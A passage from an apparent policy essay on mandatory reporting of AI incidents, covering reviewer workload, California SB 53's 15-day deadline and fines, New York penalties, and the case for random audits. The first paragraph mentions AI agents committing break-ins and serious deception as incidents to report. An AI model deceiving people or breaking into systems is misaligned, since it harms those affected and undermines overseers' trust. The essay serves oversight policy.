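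A broad definition might send officials too many trivial cases. If developers filed 20,000 reports a year, in line with Axios's "tens of thousands", and each took an hour to review, the work would occupy about 11 people full time. That is possible, but a tired reviewer could easily miss an important report. It would be better to require prompt individual reports of break-ins and serious deception, and a quarterly count of all other incidents alongside the number of agent runs. The count would take little time to review, and the number of runs would give researchers the exposure figure they lack.

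The most troubling objection to mandatory reporting is that companies may stop looking for incidents. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that never checks its logs never has to report. A developer that hides an incident faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the fine, and a much smaller share for OpenAI. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

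SB 53 gives large developers some reason to keep looking for incidents. They must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them if they don't follow their own plan. A company that promised to monitor its agents and then stopped would be breaking the law. But each company writes its own plan and can promise very little. Random audits would work better, because an auditor might find incidents that a company had missed by not looking.
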